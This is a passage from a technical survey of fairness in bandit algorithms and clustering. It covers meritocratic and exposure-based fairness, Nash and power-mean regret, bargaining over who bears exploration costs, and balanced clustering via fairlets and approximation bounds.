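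*Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) guarantees each arm a minimum share r of the rounds, which someone must set in advance. After every round t, the algorithm must have chosen the arm at least r × t times, rounded down. LinkedIn's minimum for the first k places of a ranking uses the same formula, with places instead of rounds. Whenever an arm has fallen too far behind its share, the algorithm chooses the arm furthest behind. Otherwise, any ordinary bandit algorithm can choose. The guarantee holds with certainty, whereas the other rules allow for errors while learning.

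Patil and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that respects the minimum shares. With the optimistic algorithm, this regret stops growing after a while. For repayment rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and a minimum share of 20% for the second group, the bound on regret after 10,000 loans is only 1.3 repayments. The minimum share already provides all the exploration the algorithm needs. But giving the second group its required 2,000 loans results in 600 fewer repayments than lending only to the first group, and this loss keeps growing. The algorithm also chooses the second group with certainty in any round where that group is behind its minimum share, which breaks the rule of Joseph and colleagues.

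Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, bring exposure in proportion to merit to bandits. Their example is a website that promotes new albums. An ordinary bandit algorithm soon shows only the album with the highest click rate, even if others are almost as good. Their rule sets the chance of choosing arm a to

f(μ(a)) / Σ f(μ(j)), summed over all arms j,

where the platform chooses the function f that turns average reward into merit. If merit is simply the rate, groups that repay 90% and 60% of their loans get 60% and 40% of them. If merit is the square of the rate, they get 69% and 31%. An extremely steep function brings back the ordinary bandit, in which the winner takes all.

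The table compares the rules for a lender that has finished learning. The meritocratic row shows the most profitable choice, though that rule would also allow equal shares.

| Rule | First group's share, rates 0.90 and 0.60 | First group's share, rates 0.61 and 0.60 | Repayments per 100 loans, first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meritocratic | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Chance of the best outcome | 65% | 50.5% | 79.5 |
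| Minimum share of 20% | 80% | 80% | 84 |
| In proportion to the rate | 60% | 50.4% | 78 |

Only the second and fourth rules respond to how close the groups are.

Wang and colleagues add up how far the chances are from their targets over all rounds, and their algorithms keep this total to order √(kT), ignoring logarithms. This allows some unfairness while the algorithm is still learning, so an early applicant may lose out to a worse one, which meritocratic fairness would almost always prevent. The bound requires that merit never comes close to zero and that f isn't too steep. Otherwise, small errors in the estimates can change the target shares a great deal, and in the worst case every algorithm stays unfair by a constant amount per round.

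### What near-certainty costs

The cubic penalty comes from a worst case with many nearly equal arms and no information about individual cases. In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the penalty for meritocratic fairness is much smaller in a more favourable setting. For example, a video platform picks one of a fixed set of creators for each arriving viewer, and each creator's expected watch time is a weighted sum of the viewer's features. The fairness rule must hold with probability 1 − 1/T in all T rounds and for every possible viewer, including those who never arrive.

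Regret then rises from order log T to order log² T, and Zhang and Wang prove that no algorithm this fair can do better. Ignoring constants, the extra factor is about nine at 10,000 rounds.

The extra logarithm comes from near-ties. After t rounds, the platform can be almost certain which of two creators is better for a viewer only if the gap between them is at least about √(log T / t). If the gap is smaller, it has to choose at random. Both the share of such viewers and the loss on each of them are at most proportional to this threshold, so the loss in round t is of order log T / t, which adds up to log² T over all rounds. An ordinary algorithm follows its best guess, which is typically off by about √(1/t), so its loss in round t is of order 1/t, which adds up to log T.

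The result assumes that viewers arrive at random from a fixed population, that near-ties between creators are rare, and that each creator is clearly the best for some share of viewers. Many creators on a large platform probably don't meet the last condition because they are always a close second.

Zhang and Wang also found that a little false feedback, such as faked engagement, can make a fair algorithm treat creators unfairly in a constant share of rounds without changing the order of its regret. The unfairness can fall on creators who are tied, where choosing the wrong one doesn't reduce the platform's revenue, so a platform that monitors only revenue would miss it.

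### Similar applicants, similar chances

*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues. Here the people are the contexts, and the two arms are decisions, such as approving or declining a loan. Two people's chances of approval may differ by at most L times the distance between them, so a smaller L makes the condition stricter.

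The condition applies to everyone who might ever apply, not only to those who arrive on the same day.

Suppose applicants have a single score, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the lender earns an applicant's score minus 0.5 by approving them. Without the condition, the lender approves everybody above 0.5 and earns an average of 0.125 per applicant. With L = 2, its best policy raises the chance of approval steadily from 0 at a score of 0.25 to 1 at 0.75, which earns about 0.01 less per applicant. Doubling L cuts this loss to a quarter, because the range of scores with uncertain decisions is half as wide and mistakes within it lose half as much on average. Xue and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss falls in proportion to 1/L² once L is large enough.

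Learning the best fair policy adds further regret, which grows with the number of features d. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret against that policy over T applicants is √T for up to three features and T^((d−2)/(d−1)) for four or more. For 10,000 applicants, this is about 100 with three features, 460 with four and 4,000 with eleven. Xue and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for one common way of measuring distance.

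An ordinary lender only needs to learn where approval becomes profitable. A fair lender also needs to know how many applicants are on each side of that boundary, because it should shift the gradual change from rejection to approval towards the side where mistakes affect fewer people. With many features, the boundary is a large surface, and the number of applicants on each side can vary across it.

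In simulations with four features, regret grew at close to the predicted rate when the best policy varied along the boundary, but only like √T when it didn't, so the predicted rate is a worst case. The tests on real data provide little evidence about that rate because they used only three features, compressed from eleven or twelve. They do show that a stricter condition lowers accuracy. On census records, the share of correct predictions about who earned more than $50,000 fell from 76.8% with L = 4 to 74.3% with L = 0.25.

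### Average reward as merit

Most of these rules treat an arm's average reward as the measure of what it deserves. This is easiest to accept when the arms are albums, because every click on an arm is for the same work by the same artist. When an arm stands for a group of people, each round brings a different person, so the average applied to an applicant is based on other people, whom the applicant may never have met.

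In the bank example, half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay. If the lender sees only each applicant's group, meritocratic fairness allows it to lend only to A forever. This falls far short of equal opportunity. Among 100 applicants from each group, the 20 in B who would repay have no chance of a loan, while the 50 in A who would default have the same chance as everyone else in A.

Liu and colleagues criticise the rule for protecting a whole group because of its higher average. Their own rule would give B 35% of the loans, and exposure in proportion to the repayment rate would give it 29%. Both make the division between groups less extreme, but neither recognises individual merit, so a reliable applicant in B still has no better chance than an unreliable one.

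Joseph and colleagues can partly defend their approach, because an arm can be a class of applicants whose applications look the same to the lender. The class average is then the best available estimate for each member. However, the classes depend on what the lender asks. If most of B's members rent and the form doesn't cover rent payments, the lender may be unable to identify the reliable ones. Chaining makes this worse, because once B falls below the chain, the lender stops lending to B and learns nothing more about who in B would repay.

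The contextual version is much better in this respect, since it judges people by their own applications, but it still relies on the reward being a fair measure. The follow-up paper by Joseph and colleagues states that the rule assumes an accurate link between features and true quality, and that it doesn't correct for past inequities or biased data. Suppose a cleaning platform uses customer ratings as the reward, and customers rate women slightly lower for the same work. The platform may then give every job to men. Because the rule would measure quality by these ratings, it would even forbid the platform to favour a woman over an equally good man to offset the prejudice.

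One alternative, which Zhang and Wang attribute to Grazzi and co-authors, measures merit by a candidate's rank within their own group. A woman rated above 90% of the women would count as better than a man rated above 80% of the men, whatever their actual ratings. This removes the effect of any prejudice that lowers all women's ratings without changing their order, but it also removes real differences between groups. A lender using this measure would have to prefer an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying to one with a 60% chance if the first came from a group that repays less often and ranked higher in it than the second did in their own group.

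## Bandit learning when the people served bear the cost

When the arms are treatments and each round is a new patient, fairness is owed to the patients rather than the drugs. Early patients are more likely to get an inferior drug, and what doctors learn from them mostly benefits later patients. Ordinary regret adds up the losses across all patients, so it doesn't measure how those losses are distributed among them.

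### A score that notices sacrifice

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, change the way they score the algorithm. Write m(t) for the expected reward of patient t, judged before the trial starts, when nobody knows which treatment that patient will get. If the best treatment has a success rate of μ\* and there are T patients,

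Nash regret = μ\* − (m(1) × m(2) × … × m(T))^(1/T).

The second term is the geometric mean of the expected rewards, whereas ordinary regret per patient uses their average. The name comes from Nash social welfare, the product of people's benefits, which was also used earlier to divide customers between the two electricians.

Suppose the best treatment works for 80% of patients, and compare two ways of treating four people:

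| Expected success rates | Average | Geometric mean | Ordinary regret per patient | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The second plan sacrifices the first patient, and only Nash regret registers this.

The protection is weaker in a large trial. If 10 of 1,000 patients get a treatment that works 10% of the time and everyone else gets the best one, ordinary regret is 0.007 per patient and Nash regret is only 0.016. But if even one patient's expected reward is exactly zero, the product of expected rewards is zero and Nash regret rises to 0.8.

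The standard optimistic algorithm fails by this strict measure. In an example from Barman and colleagues, it chooses between a treatment that always works and one that almost never does. With 10,000 patients, it gives the useless treatment to at least nine of them, which hardly affects the average but pushes the geometric mean almost to zero.

Their own algorithm starts by assigning treatments at random. With k treatments, every patient then has at least a 1/k chance of the best one, so nobody's expected reward falls below μ\*/k. Afterwards, the algorithm always picks the treatment with the highest value of

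estimated success rate + 4 × √(estimated success rate × log T / patients treated with it so far).

The usual optimistic margin does not include the estimate under the square root. Including it gives a small margin to treatments that rarely work, so the algorithm soon stops trying them.

A refined version keeps Nash regret to order √(k log T / T). No algorithm can reduce even ordinary regret below order √(k/T), and Nash regret is never lower than ordinary regret, so fairness increases the achievable regret by at most a logarithmic factor. The constants are large, however. In the basic version, the random phase lasts for 16 × √(kT log T / log k) patients, which is about 8,200 out of 10,000 when there are two treatments. The share falls to a tenth only when there are about a million patients.

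### From the average to the worst-off patient

The average and the geometric mean both belong to the family of power means,

M(p) = [(m(1)^p + … + m(T)^p) / T]^(1/p).

M(p) is the average when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest expected reward of any patient, which is the worst-group criterion applied to individuals. For the plan that sacrifices the first patient, M(p) is 0.60 at p = 1, 0.46 at p = 0, 0.29 at p = −1 and 0.13 at p = −5, and the limit is 0.10. *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (2024) introduced power-mean regret, defined as μ\* − M(p).

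The guarantees in that paper apply only if every arm's average reward is above a threshold that falls as T grows. This condition is so demanding that a trial of two treatments would need more than a billion patients before even a treatment that always works could meet it.

*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2025) removes this condition with a simpler algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly tries the treatments in random order until one has clearly performed well, then switches to the standard optimistic algorithm. For p between 0 and 1, its regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. The method also allows treatments to harm some individuals, as long as none is harmful on average.

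For negative p, their bound was of order k^((|p|+1)/2) / √T, and nobody knew whether it had to grow so steeply with the number of treatments. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury, July 2026) settled the question by showing that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible rate is √(k/T) down to p = −1 and √(k^|p| / T) below that. With ten treatments, p = −1 therefore does not increase regret, while p = −3 makes it about ten times as large. Regret falls with the square root of T, so bringing it back down takes about 100 times as many patients.

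The proof uses a case in which one of the k treatments works and the others are useless. At first, any algorithm has no data to guide its choice, so early patients have about a 1/k chance of the right treatment, and a strongly negative p gives their low expected rewards more weight. Uniform exploration makes this worse by keeping the chance at 1/k for a long time. The new algorithm explores unevenly until it finds any treatment that clearly helps. It then pairs every risky trial with a use of that treatment, which keeps expected rewards from falling too low while it tests for a better one.

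### What happens on an actual run

All of these results average each patient's possible outcomes before comparing patients. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a clinical trial happens only once, and instead computes the geometric mean for each possible run and then averages over the runs.

Two patients can each receive one of two treatments, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. A coin toss could decide which patient gets the better treatment, or which treatment both get. Each patient's expected reward is 0.5 either way, so the original measure gives 0.5 in both cases. Ghosh's measure gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 in the first case, where one patient always gets a much worse treatment than the other. It gives 0.5 in the second, the average of 0.9 and 0.1, because both patients get the same treatment. His measure therefore reflects inequality that the original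 does not when a lottery gives patients equal expected rewards.

Ghosh proves that a modified version of Barman and colleagues' algorithm achieves the same rate, √(k log T / T), under this stricter measure. A similar bound holds with high probability for a single run. But every treatment must have an average reward above zero, since otherwise one patient who receives a useless treatment reduces the run's score to zero. The size of the lowest average reward hardly matters, because it affects only the smaller terms of the bound.

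Barman and colleagues had already defined the stricter measure in an appendix, but they set it aside because it does not assess each patient's prospects in advance. As with lotteries over rankings, the choice between the two measures depends on whether a fair chance is enough when each person gets only one result.

### How a majority can hurt a minority

The burden of exploration can also fall unevenly on groups. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which a majority's presence makes a minority worse off, even though more users should mean more data and better decisions for everybody.

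A navigation app sends drivers to a common destination over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the other 5% can use either. Only this last group, one driver in 400, depends on the app's choice.

An optimistic algorithm favours the bridge it has less data on. If it serves everyone, it has far more data on the top bridge, so it sends drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If it serves only the minority, most of its data come from the bottom bridge, so it sends those drivers over the top one. When the top bridge is slightly better, the minority's regret is of order √T with the majority present and below a constant without the majority. When the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence reduces the minority's regret by order √T.

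No algorithm can achieve the better of the two results in every case. The bridges differ by only 1/√T, which is too little to detect reliably in T trips. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has an expected minority regret of order √T.

The harm in this example is real but tiny. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.001 in expected reward, on a scale where a good trip counts as 1. If all 2,500 drivers with a choice were sent over the worse bridge, they would have 2.5 fewer good trips in total. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, point out that the effect depends on making the bridges more alike as the number of drivers grows. If the difference stays fixed, the majority's presence can only help in the long run. This limits the result but doesn't refute it, because real services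 have finitely many users and many close choices.

### Bargaining over who explores

Baek and Farias found a more persistent unfairness. In their simplest example, patients in group A can take treatment 1 or 2, and those in group B can take treatment 1 or 3. The average rewards of treatments 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.5 and 0.7, so treatment 1 is the worse option for both groups, but somebody has to try it to find out. Each trial lowers a patient's expected reward by 0.5 in group A and 0.7 in group B, so total regret is lowest if A does all the exploring.

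The standard optimistic algorithm produces this division without anyone intending it. Its optimistic estimate for treatment 1 rises slowly while nobody takes the treatment. When the estimate passes 0.5, the algorithm tries the treatment on someone in A, and the estimate falls. The estimate almost never reaches 0.7, so the algorithm hardly ever tries the treatment on anyone in B. Baek and Farias prove that whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any algorithm with the lowest possible total regret leaves that group no better off in the long run than if it had learned alone.

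They propose the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains. A group's gain is how much less regret it has than it would have alone. Nash derived the rule from four conditions: no group could gain more without another losing, groups in identical positions gain equally, changing the units of measurement does not affect the outcome, and neither does removing options that were not chosen.

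For the example, their formulas give these long-run regrets, as multiples of log T:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash bargaining | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Bargaining moves about a quarter of the trials to B. In a simulation with 3,000 patients, total regret was 4.7% higher than with the standard algorithm.

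The price of fairness here is the share of the groups' total gain that is lost through bargaining. In random test problems with 3 to 50 groups, the median was between 1.5% and 7.3%. In problems designed so that sharing would greatly reduce the total gain, it was 33% to 52%.

Baek and Farias also applied the method to dosing warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients and had the algorithm choose a low, medium or high dose based on a few medical and genetic features. They do not name the races in the paper.

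| Group | Regret alone | Regret, lowest total | Regret, bargaining | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | +8% |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 | −29% |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 | +224% |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 | +18% |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 | −11% |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, race C bears 90% of the cost of exploration and gains little from the other groups' data. Bargaining triples race C's gain and lowers the combined gain of the three races by only 0.8%. For the age groups, bargaining lowers the combined gain by 5.7% according to these figures, although the paper gives 6.1%.

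These figures are long-run calculations from a model fitted to the records, not results from patients whom the algorithm treated. Race C still bears 68% of the loss and race A none, because the rule judges each group against what it would have lost alone. A group whose doses are hard to learn therefore starts from a weak bargaining position. The algorithm also sets the number of trials separately for each race, so two patients with the same medical features could face different chances of an experimental dose because of their race. That conflicts with individual fairness, and a hospital would find it very hard to defend.

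### One choice for people who disagree

So far, each choice has affected one person. In *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hossain, Micha and Shah (2021) consider choices that affect several people at once, each of whom may prefer a different arm. The algorithm has to learn a fair lottery over the arms.

Suppose three colleagues share an office. Two enjoy only jazz and the third enjoys only rock. Playing jazz all day gives the highest total enjoyment but leaves the third with nothing. If jazz plays a share x of the time and rock plays the rest, the product of their enjoyment is x × x × (1 − x). This is highest at x = 2/3, so maximizing the product gives the third colleague rock a third of the time.

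The best lottery is the same whether the algorithm maximises this product or its geometric mean, but the choice greatly affects regret. Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, report that earlier work achieved regret of order √T for the product. They prove that for the geometric mean of N people's rewards, the best possible order is T^((N−1)/N), ignoring logarithms. For ten people and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 4,000 for the geometric mean, compared with 100 for the product.

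The geometric mean is so much harder because it is very steep near zero. If nine people have a reward of 1 and the tenth has 0.01, the product is 0.01 but the geometric mean is 0.63. Mistaking the tenth person's reward for zero makes both measures zero, which is an error of 0.01 in the product but 0.63 in the geometric mean. Zhang and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because doubling everyone's reward doubles it, whereas the product of ten rewards grows 1,024-fold. They prove that an algorithm cannot learn under either measure if rewards can change arbitrarily over time and it sees only the results of the arm it chose.

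*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) applies Nash welfare to people's shares in the decision instead of their rewards. Suppose the rock fan gets 0.6 from jazz and 1 from rock. Playing jazz all day now maximises the product of rewards, because the rock fan no longer loses much. If a person's share in the decision is how often their favourite plays, maximising the product of shares still gives rock a third of the time. The second rule seems better when having a say matters in itself, and worse when following one person's mild preference would greatly reduce two others' rewards.

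### Learning without experiments

The simplest way to avoid sacrificing some patients for later ones is never to experiment on them. A greedy algorithm does this by always choosing the treatment that currently looks best. But it may stop learning about the other treatments, just as a lender stops learning about a group if it never returns to it after a poor early record.

Raghavan and colleagues show that greedy learning works well if the cases are varied enough. In their model, an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone, and every feature varies a little at random. A news site, for example, might predict interest from an article's length, difficulty and topic. Because the available articles keep changing, the site also learns about other articles when it recommends the most promising one.

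Under these conditions, a greedy algorithm that updates its estimates in batches performs within logarithmic factors of the best possible algorithm, averaged over the possible weights. Its regret is at most of order T^(1/3), ignoring logarithms, compared with √T in the worst case without such variety. The harm from a majority's presence also nearly disappears.

The two bridges violate these conditions because crossing one gives no information about the other. The same is true of two unrelated drugs. Greedy learning is therefore most promising for recommendations, where a bad choice does little harm, and least reliable for a new drug, where avoiding experiments would be most valuable. Groups can still sometimes explore for each other without sacrificing their own interests. If treatment 1 were best for group A, A's patients would take it for their own benefit, and group B would learn from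 their results.

### Asking people, or paying them

Patients who agree to a treatment for the sake of others, knowing it may be worse for them, have a much weaker complaint than patients whom an algorithm enrolled without asking. But consent does not settle who should bear the burden. People with poor alternatives have the strongest reason to accept an experimental treatment, so a trial that relies on volunteers could distribute the burden the same way as the algorithm with the lowest total regret. Meaningful consent is also hard to obtain when a website runs thousands of small experiments a day.

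Baek and Farias cite a line of research on getting people to explore by controlling what they know about earlier results. This may work, but it is close to the opposite of informed consent. Other researchers propose paying people to explore. Raghavan and colleagues caution that incentives to explore tend to reduce performance and depend on assumptions about how people behave.

In the example with three treatments, payment could do better than sharing the trials. If group A does all the exploring, it loses 4.0. If B then pays A half of the 2.9 that B saves, A's net loss is 2.6 instead of the 3.0 under bargaining, and B's is still 1.4. This looks like a good solution when the loss is a slower route or a dull article, but it assumes that money can make up for the loss, which is doubtful when the loss is a stroke or a serious bleed from the wrong dose of warfarin. Payment would also attract those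 who need the money most, so the poor could end up bearing most of the medical risk, even if they all agreed to it.

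## Clusters that mirror the population

Unlike a bandit algorithm, which receives feedback on whether a treatment worked, an algorithm that divides people into k clusters receives none. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) stress in *Fair Clustering* that different algorithms can produce very different clusters from the same data.

Equal opportunity cannot be measured without true labels, but demographic parity can, because it depends only on each person's group and outcome. If the outcome is the cluster a person is assigned to, parity requires every cluster to contain the groups in the same proportions as the population.

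### What clustering minimises

Most of this research uses clusters with a centre, such as a school for the pupils around it or a typical customer who stands for a market segment. Three objectives are common. Suppose three houses stand at kilometres 0, 1 and 5 of a road and share one centre:

| Objective | What it minimises | Best place for the centre | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | Longest distance to a centre | 2.5 km | 2.5 km |
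| k-median | Total distance | 1 km | 5 km |
| k-means | Total squared distance | 2 km | 14 km² |

Finding the best k centres is NP-hard for all three, so researchers look for fast algorithms with a small approximation factor. For k-center, a simple method guarantees a factor of 2, meaning its longest distance is at most twice the best possible. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP.

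### Balance

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, started this line of work with two groups, red and blue. They define the balance of a cluster as

min(red ÷ blue, blue ÷ red),

and the balance of a whole clustering as that of its least balanced cluster. A cluster of 4 women and 8 men has a balance of 0.5, and a cluster of only men has a balance of 0. No clustering can be more balanced than the data.

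Balance is attractive because it protects people before anyone has decided how to use the clusters. If 100 women and 100 men are in perfectly balanced clusters, any offer made to whole clusters reaches the same share of each sex. This protection weakens quickly as the rule loosens. With a balance of 0.5, a cluster can contain 20 of the women and 40 of the men, so an offer to that cluster reaches 20% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is half the men's, far below the four-fifths ratio in American employment guidelines.

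### Two towns

Ten red people live in one town and ten blue people live in another, 100 km away. Everyone has to use one of two centres. Ordinary k-median puts a centre in each town, so nobody has to travel.

Under perfect balance, each red person must share a centre with a different blue person. Wherever that centre is, the two of them together travel at least 100 km, so the ten pairs travel at least 1,000 km. Adding more centres doesn't help. The price of fairness, usually the fair cost divided by the ordinary cost, is infinite here. Looser rules are cheaper:

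| Balance required | Smallest clusters' mix that meets it | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal numbers | 1,000 km |
| 1/2 | One to two | 700 km |
| 1/4 | One to four | 400 km |
| 1/9 | One to nine | 200 km |
| None | Any | 0 km |

The total also doesn't show who travels. If both centres are in the red town, every blue person travels 100 km and no red person travels. If both are halfway, everyone travels 50 km. The k-median cost is the same in both cases, but the k-means cost is lower at the halfway point because it penalises long trips more.

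### Fairlets

Most clustering algorithms assign each point to its nearest centre, but a balance requirement can force some points into clusters with more distant centres. Chierichetti and colleagues therefore deal with balance first. They split the data into fairlets, very small sets that are already balanced, and then cluster the fairlets as if each were a single point. Merging balanced sets always gives a balanced set, so the final clusters are balanced too.

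For perfect balance, a fairlet is one red and one blue person. The algorithm pairs everybody to minimize the total distance within pairs for k-median, or the longest such distance for k-center. For a balance of 1/t, where t is a whole number, a fairlet has one person of one colour and up to t of the other. The algorithm finds these fairlets by solving a flow problem, in which one unit leaves each blue person and one unit reaches each red person through a network whose links are weighted by distance. The flow with the smallest total weight determines who is grouped together. An ordinary algorithm then clusters one representative from each fairlet, and the other members join their representative's cluster.

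For k-median, pairing people this way adds a limited amount to the total distance between people and their centres. Two people who share a centre in the best fair clustering are no farther apart than the sum of their distances to it, so the distances within the best pairs add up to no more than that clustering's total. Clustering the representatives with the paper's algorithm then adds at most 1 + √3 times that total. The final clustering's total distance is therefore at most about 3.73 times the best possible for perfect balance, and t + 2.73 times for a balance of 1/t. This factor gets worse as the rule gets looser, although a looser rule can never increase the total distance of the best fair clustering.

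For k-center, Chierichetti and colleagues give an approximation factor of 3 for perfect balance and 4 otherwise. The proof of the 3 seems to overlook that two people on opposite sides of a centre can be twice as far from each other as either is from the centre. When the argument accounts for this, it gives a factor of 4 in both cases. They also prove that finding the best fairlets is NP-hard when t is 3 or more.

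Tests of the fairlet method used up to 1,000 records each from three datasets: hospital records of people with diabetes, calls by a Portuguese bank, and the American census. In four of six tests, ordinary clustering produced at least one cluster containing only one group when the number of clusters was large. On the bank data, ordinary k-median produced three such clusters from k = 12. The fairlet method kept the required balance of 0.5, but with greater distances between records and their cluster centers.

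### What fairlets cost

A later comparison puts numbers on these costs. Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, set their own method against fairlets and against *Scalable fair clustering*, which speeds up the fairlet step from more than quadratic to nearly linear time. All three used k-median with 20 clusters and a required balance of 0.5:

| Data | Fairlets | Faster fairlets | Bera and colleagues |
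|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 1,000 records | 555,000 | 603,000 | 243,000 |
| Census, 600 records | 36.5 million | 24.1 million | 4.24 million |

With fairlets, the clustering objective (lower is better) is more than twice as high on the bank data and 8.6 times as high on the census data. Most of the increase seems to come from the fairlet method rather than from requiring balance.

However, the gap on the census data is suspiciously large. In their tests, Chierichetti and colleagues used an ordinary clustering algorithm with an approximation factor of 5, for which their method guarantees a cost at most seven times that of the best fair clustering. The comparison took its fairlet figures from earlier work, so the samples may differ, and Bera and colleagues' method can slightly violate the balance rule.

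The census distances are also hard to interpret. In the result with the shortest distances, the average person is about 7,000 units from their centre, which age, schooling and working hours can't explain. Most of that distance must come from capital gains and "final weight", the number statisticians use to scale each survey record up to the population. Clusters based largely on a survey weight are a poor guide to how much balance would increase distances in a real application.

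### Upper and lower shares

A single balance figure is a poor fit for a small minority. If 90 men and 10 women must have a balance of at least 1/12, a cluster of one man and two women is allowed, although women are a tenth of the population. Bera and colleagues instead set a lower share β and an upper share α for each group i, and every cluster C must satisfy

β(i) × |C| ≤ members of i in C ≤ α(i) × |C|.

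The groups can overlap, so a Black woman counts towards the limits for women and for Black people.

Their method runs any ordinary clustering algorithm, keeps its centres and changes only which centre each person is assigned to. This works because those centres always allow a fair assignment with a reasonably small total distance. One such assignment moves each cluster of the best fair clustering, whole, to the ordinary centre nearest its own centre. The result is fair because merging clusters that respect the limits gives a cluster that does too. Someone who was x km from their fair centre and y km from their ordinary one travels at most 2x + y km. If the ordinary algorithm has an approximation factor of ρ, the total distance is therefore at most ρ + 2 times that of the best fair clustering.

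The best fair clustering is unknown, but a linear program can find an assignment whose objective value is at least as low. The program may split a person between several centres, and moving each person to a single centre can break the limits slightly. If nobody belongs to more than Δ groups, each cluster misses the limits by at most 4Δ + 3 people for any group. That is 11 people when everyone belongs to two groups, one for sex and one for race, and the bound improves to 3 when groups don't overlap.

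The limits allowed a group that makes up half the population to form between 40% and 62.5% of each cluster. In tests with two traits, the largest violation was about 3 people, while ordinary clustering missed the same limits by up to 773 people on the census data. With up to ten clusters, the k-means objective rose by at most 15%. Enforcing the limits for sex alone left some census clusters very unbalanced by race, while enforcing them for race also balanced the clusters by sex.

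Under the same limits, people in the two towns would have to travel 800 km instead of 0 km. How much distance balance adds depends mainly on how far apart the groups are in the data, so the 15% figure is a poor guide for a segregated city.

An increase in average distance can also fall on one group. In *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations*, Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian (2020) created a majority group of 250 points and a minority group of 50 some distance away. Requiring balanced clusters raised the minority's average distance to a centre from 0.68 to 3.48 and lowered the majority's from 0.51 to 0.43. On bank and census samples with groups of equal size, no group's average changed by more than about 2%.

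### How close an algorithm can get

Exact proportions can be impossible regardless of the distances between points. With 51 women and 50 men, the only clustering that matches the population exactly puts everyone in one cluster. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) notes that some numbers of clusters make it impossible to match the data's own balance. One remedy, in *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026), is to leave out a few points. In the example above, leaving out one woman would allow up to 50 perfectly balanced clusters.

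Several results from 2026 narrow down what efficient algorithms can guarantee:

| Problem | Approximation factor | Can it improve? |
|---|---|---|
| k-center, exact population shares | 5 | Open |
| k-center, each group off by at most one person | 3 | Open |
| k-means, limits on shares, people may be split | About 3 | No, unless P = NP |
| k-median, exact pairwise limits | Order log k | Open, but probably very hard |
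| k-means, exact pairwise limits | Order k log k | Open |

Cheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A (3 + ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound*, improve the best factor for split k-means from 5 to just over 3. Splitting means that a person may belong 70% to one cluster and 30% to another, which makes sense for deliveries from two warehouses but not for pupils and schools. The new factor holds when the number of measurements per person is fixed, and it can be as close to 3 as the user likes if the algorithm runs for longer. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 3, even if all the points lie on a line. Because k-means adds up squared distances, a factor of 3 in that sum means about 1.7 in typical distance. If people can't be split, the algorithm can assign each of them to one of the same centres without raising the sum,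 and each cluster is then off by at most two people per group, provided the groups don't overlap.

Violating a fairness rule by two people hardly matters in a cluster of 1,000, but in a cluster of ten, those two may be a group's only members. *Tight Approximations for Pairwise Fair Clustering via Scalar Repair on Tree Embeddings* (Vakilian, 2026) therefore allows no violations. It requires that no group in a cluster have more than t times as many members as any other. The algorithm is randomized, but the randomness affects only the objective value, and the clusters always satisfy the rule.

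The algorithm starts from ordinary centres and arranges them as the leaves of a tree, with nearby centres on the same branch. It then gives each centre a base number h, and the centre must receive between h and t × h people from every group. Suppose t = 2 and two neighbouring centres have bases of 3 and 5. They take 3 to 6 and 5 to 10 people from each group, or 8 to 16 together, which is the range for a base of 8. One number can therefore describe a whole branch, however many groups there are. This lets the algorithm search for good bases quickly and then move as few people as it can, over short distances.

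For k-median, the expected objective value is within a factor of order log k of the optimum. The previous bound was of order k² × (number of groups) × t. With 20 centres, four groups and t = 2, the factor falls from about 3,200 to about 3, ignoring constants. Nobody knows whether a constant factor is possible. Vakilian points out that any factor of lower order than log k would also improve the best known guarantee for a classic problem in which each centre has limited capacity, which has stood at log k for decades.

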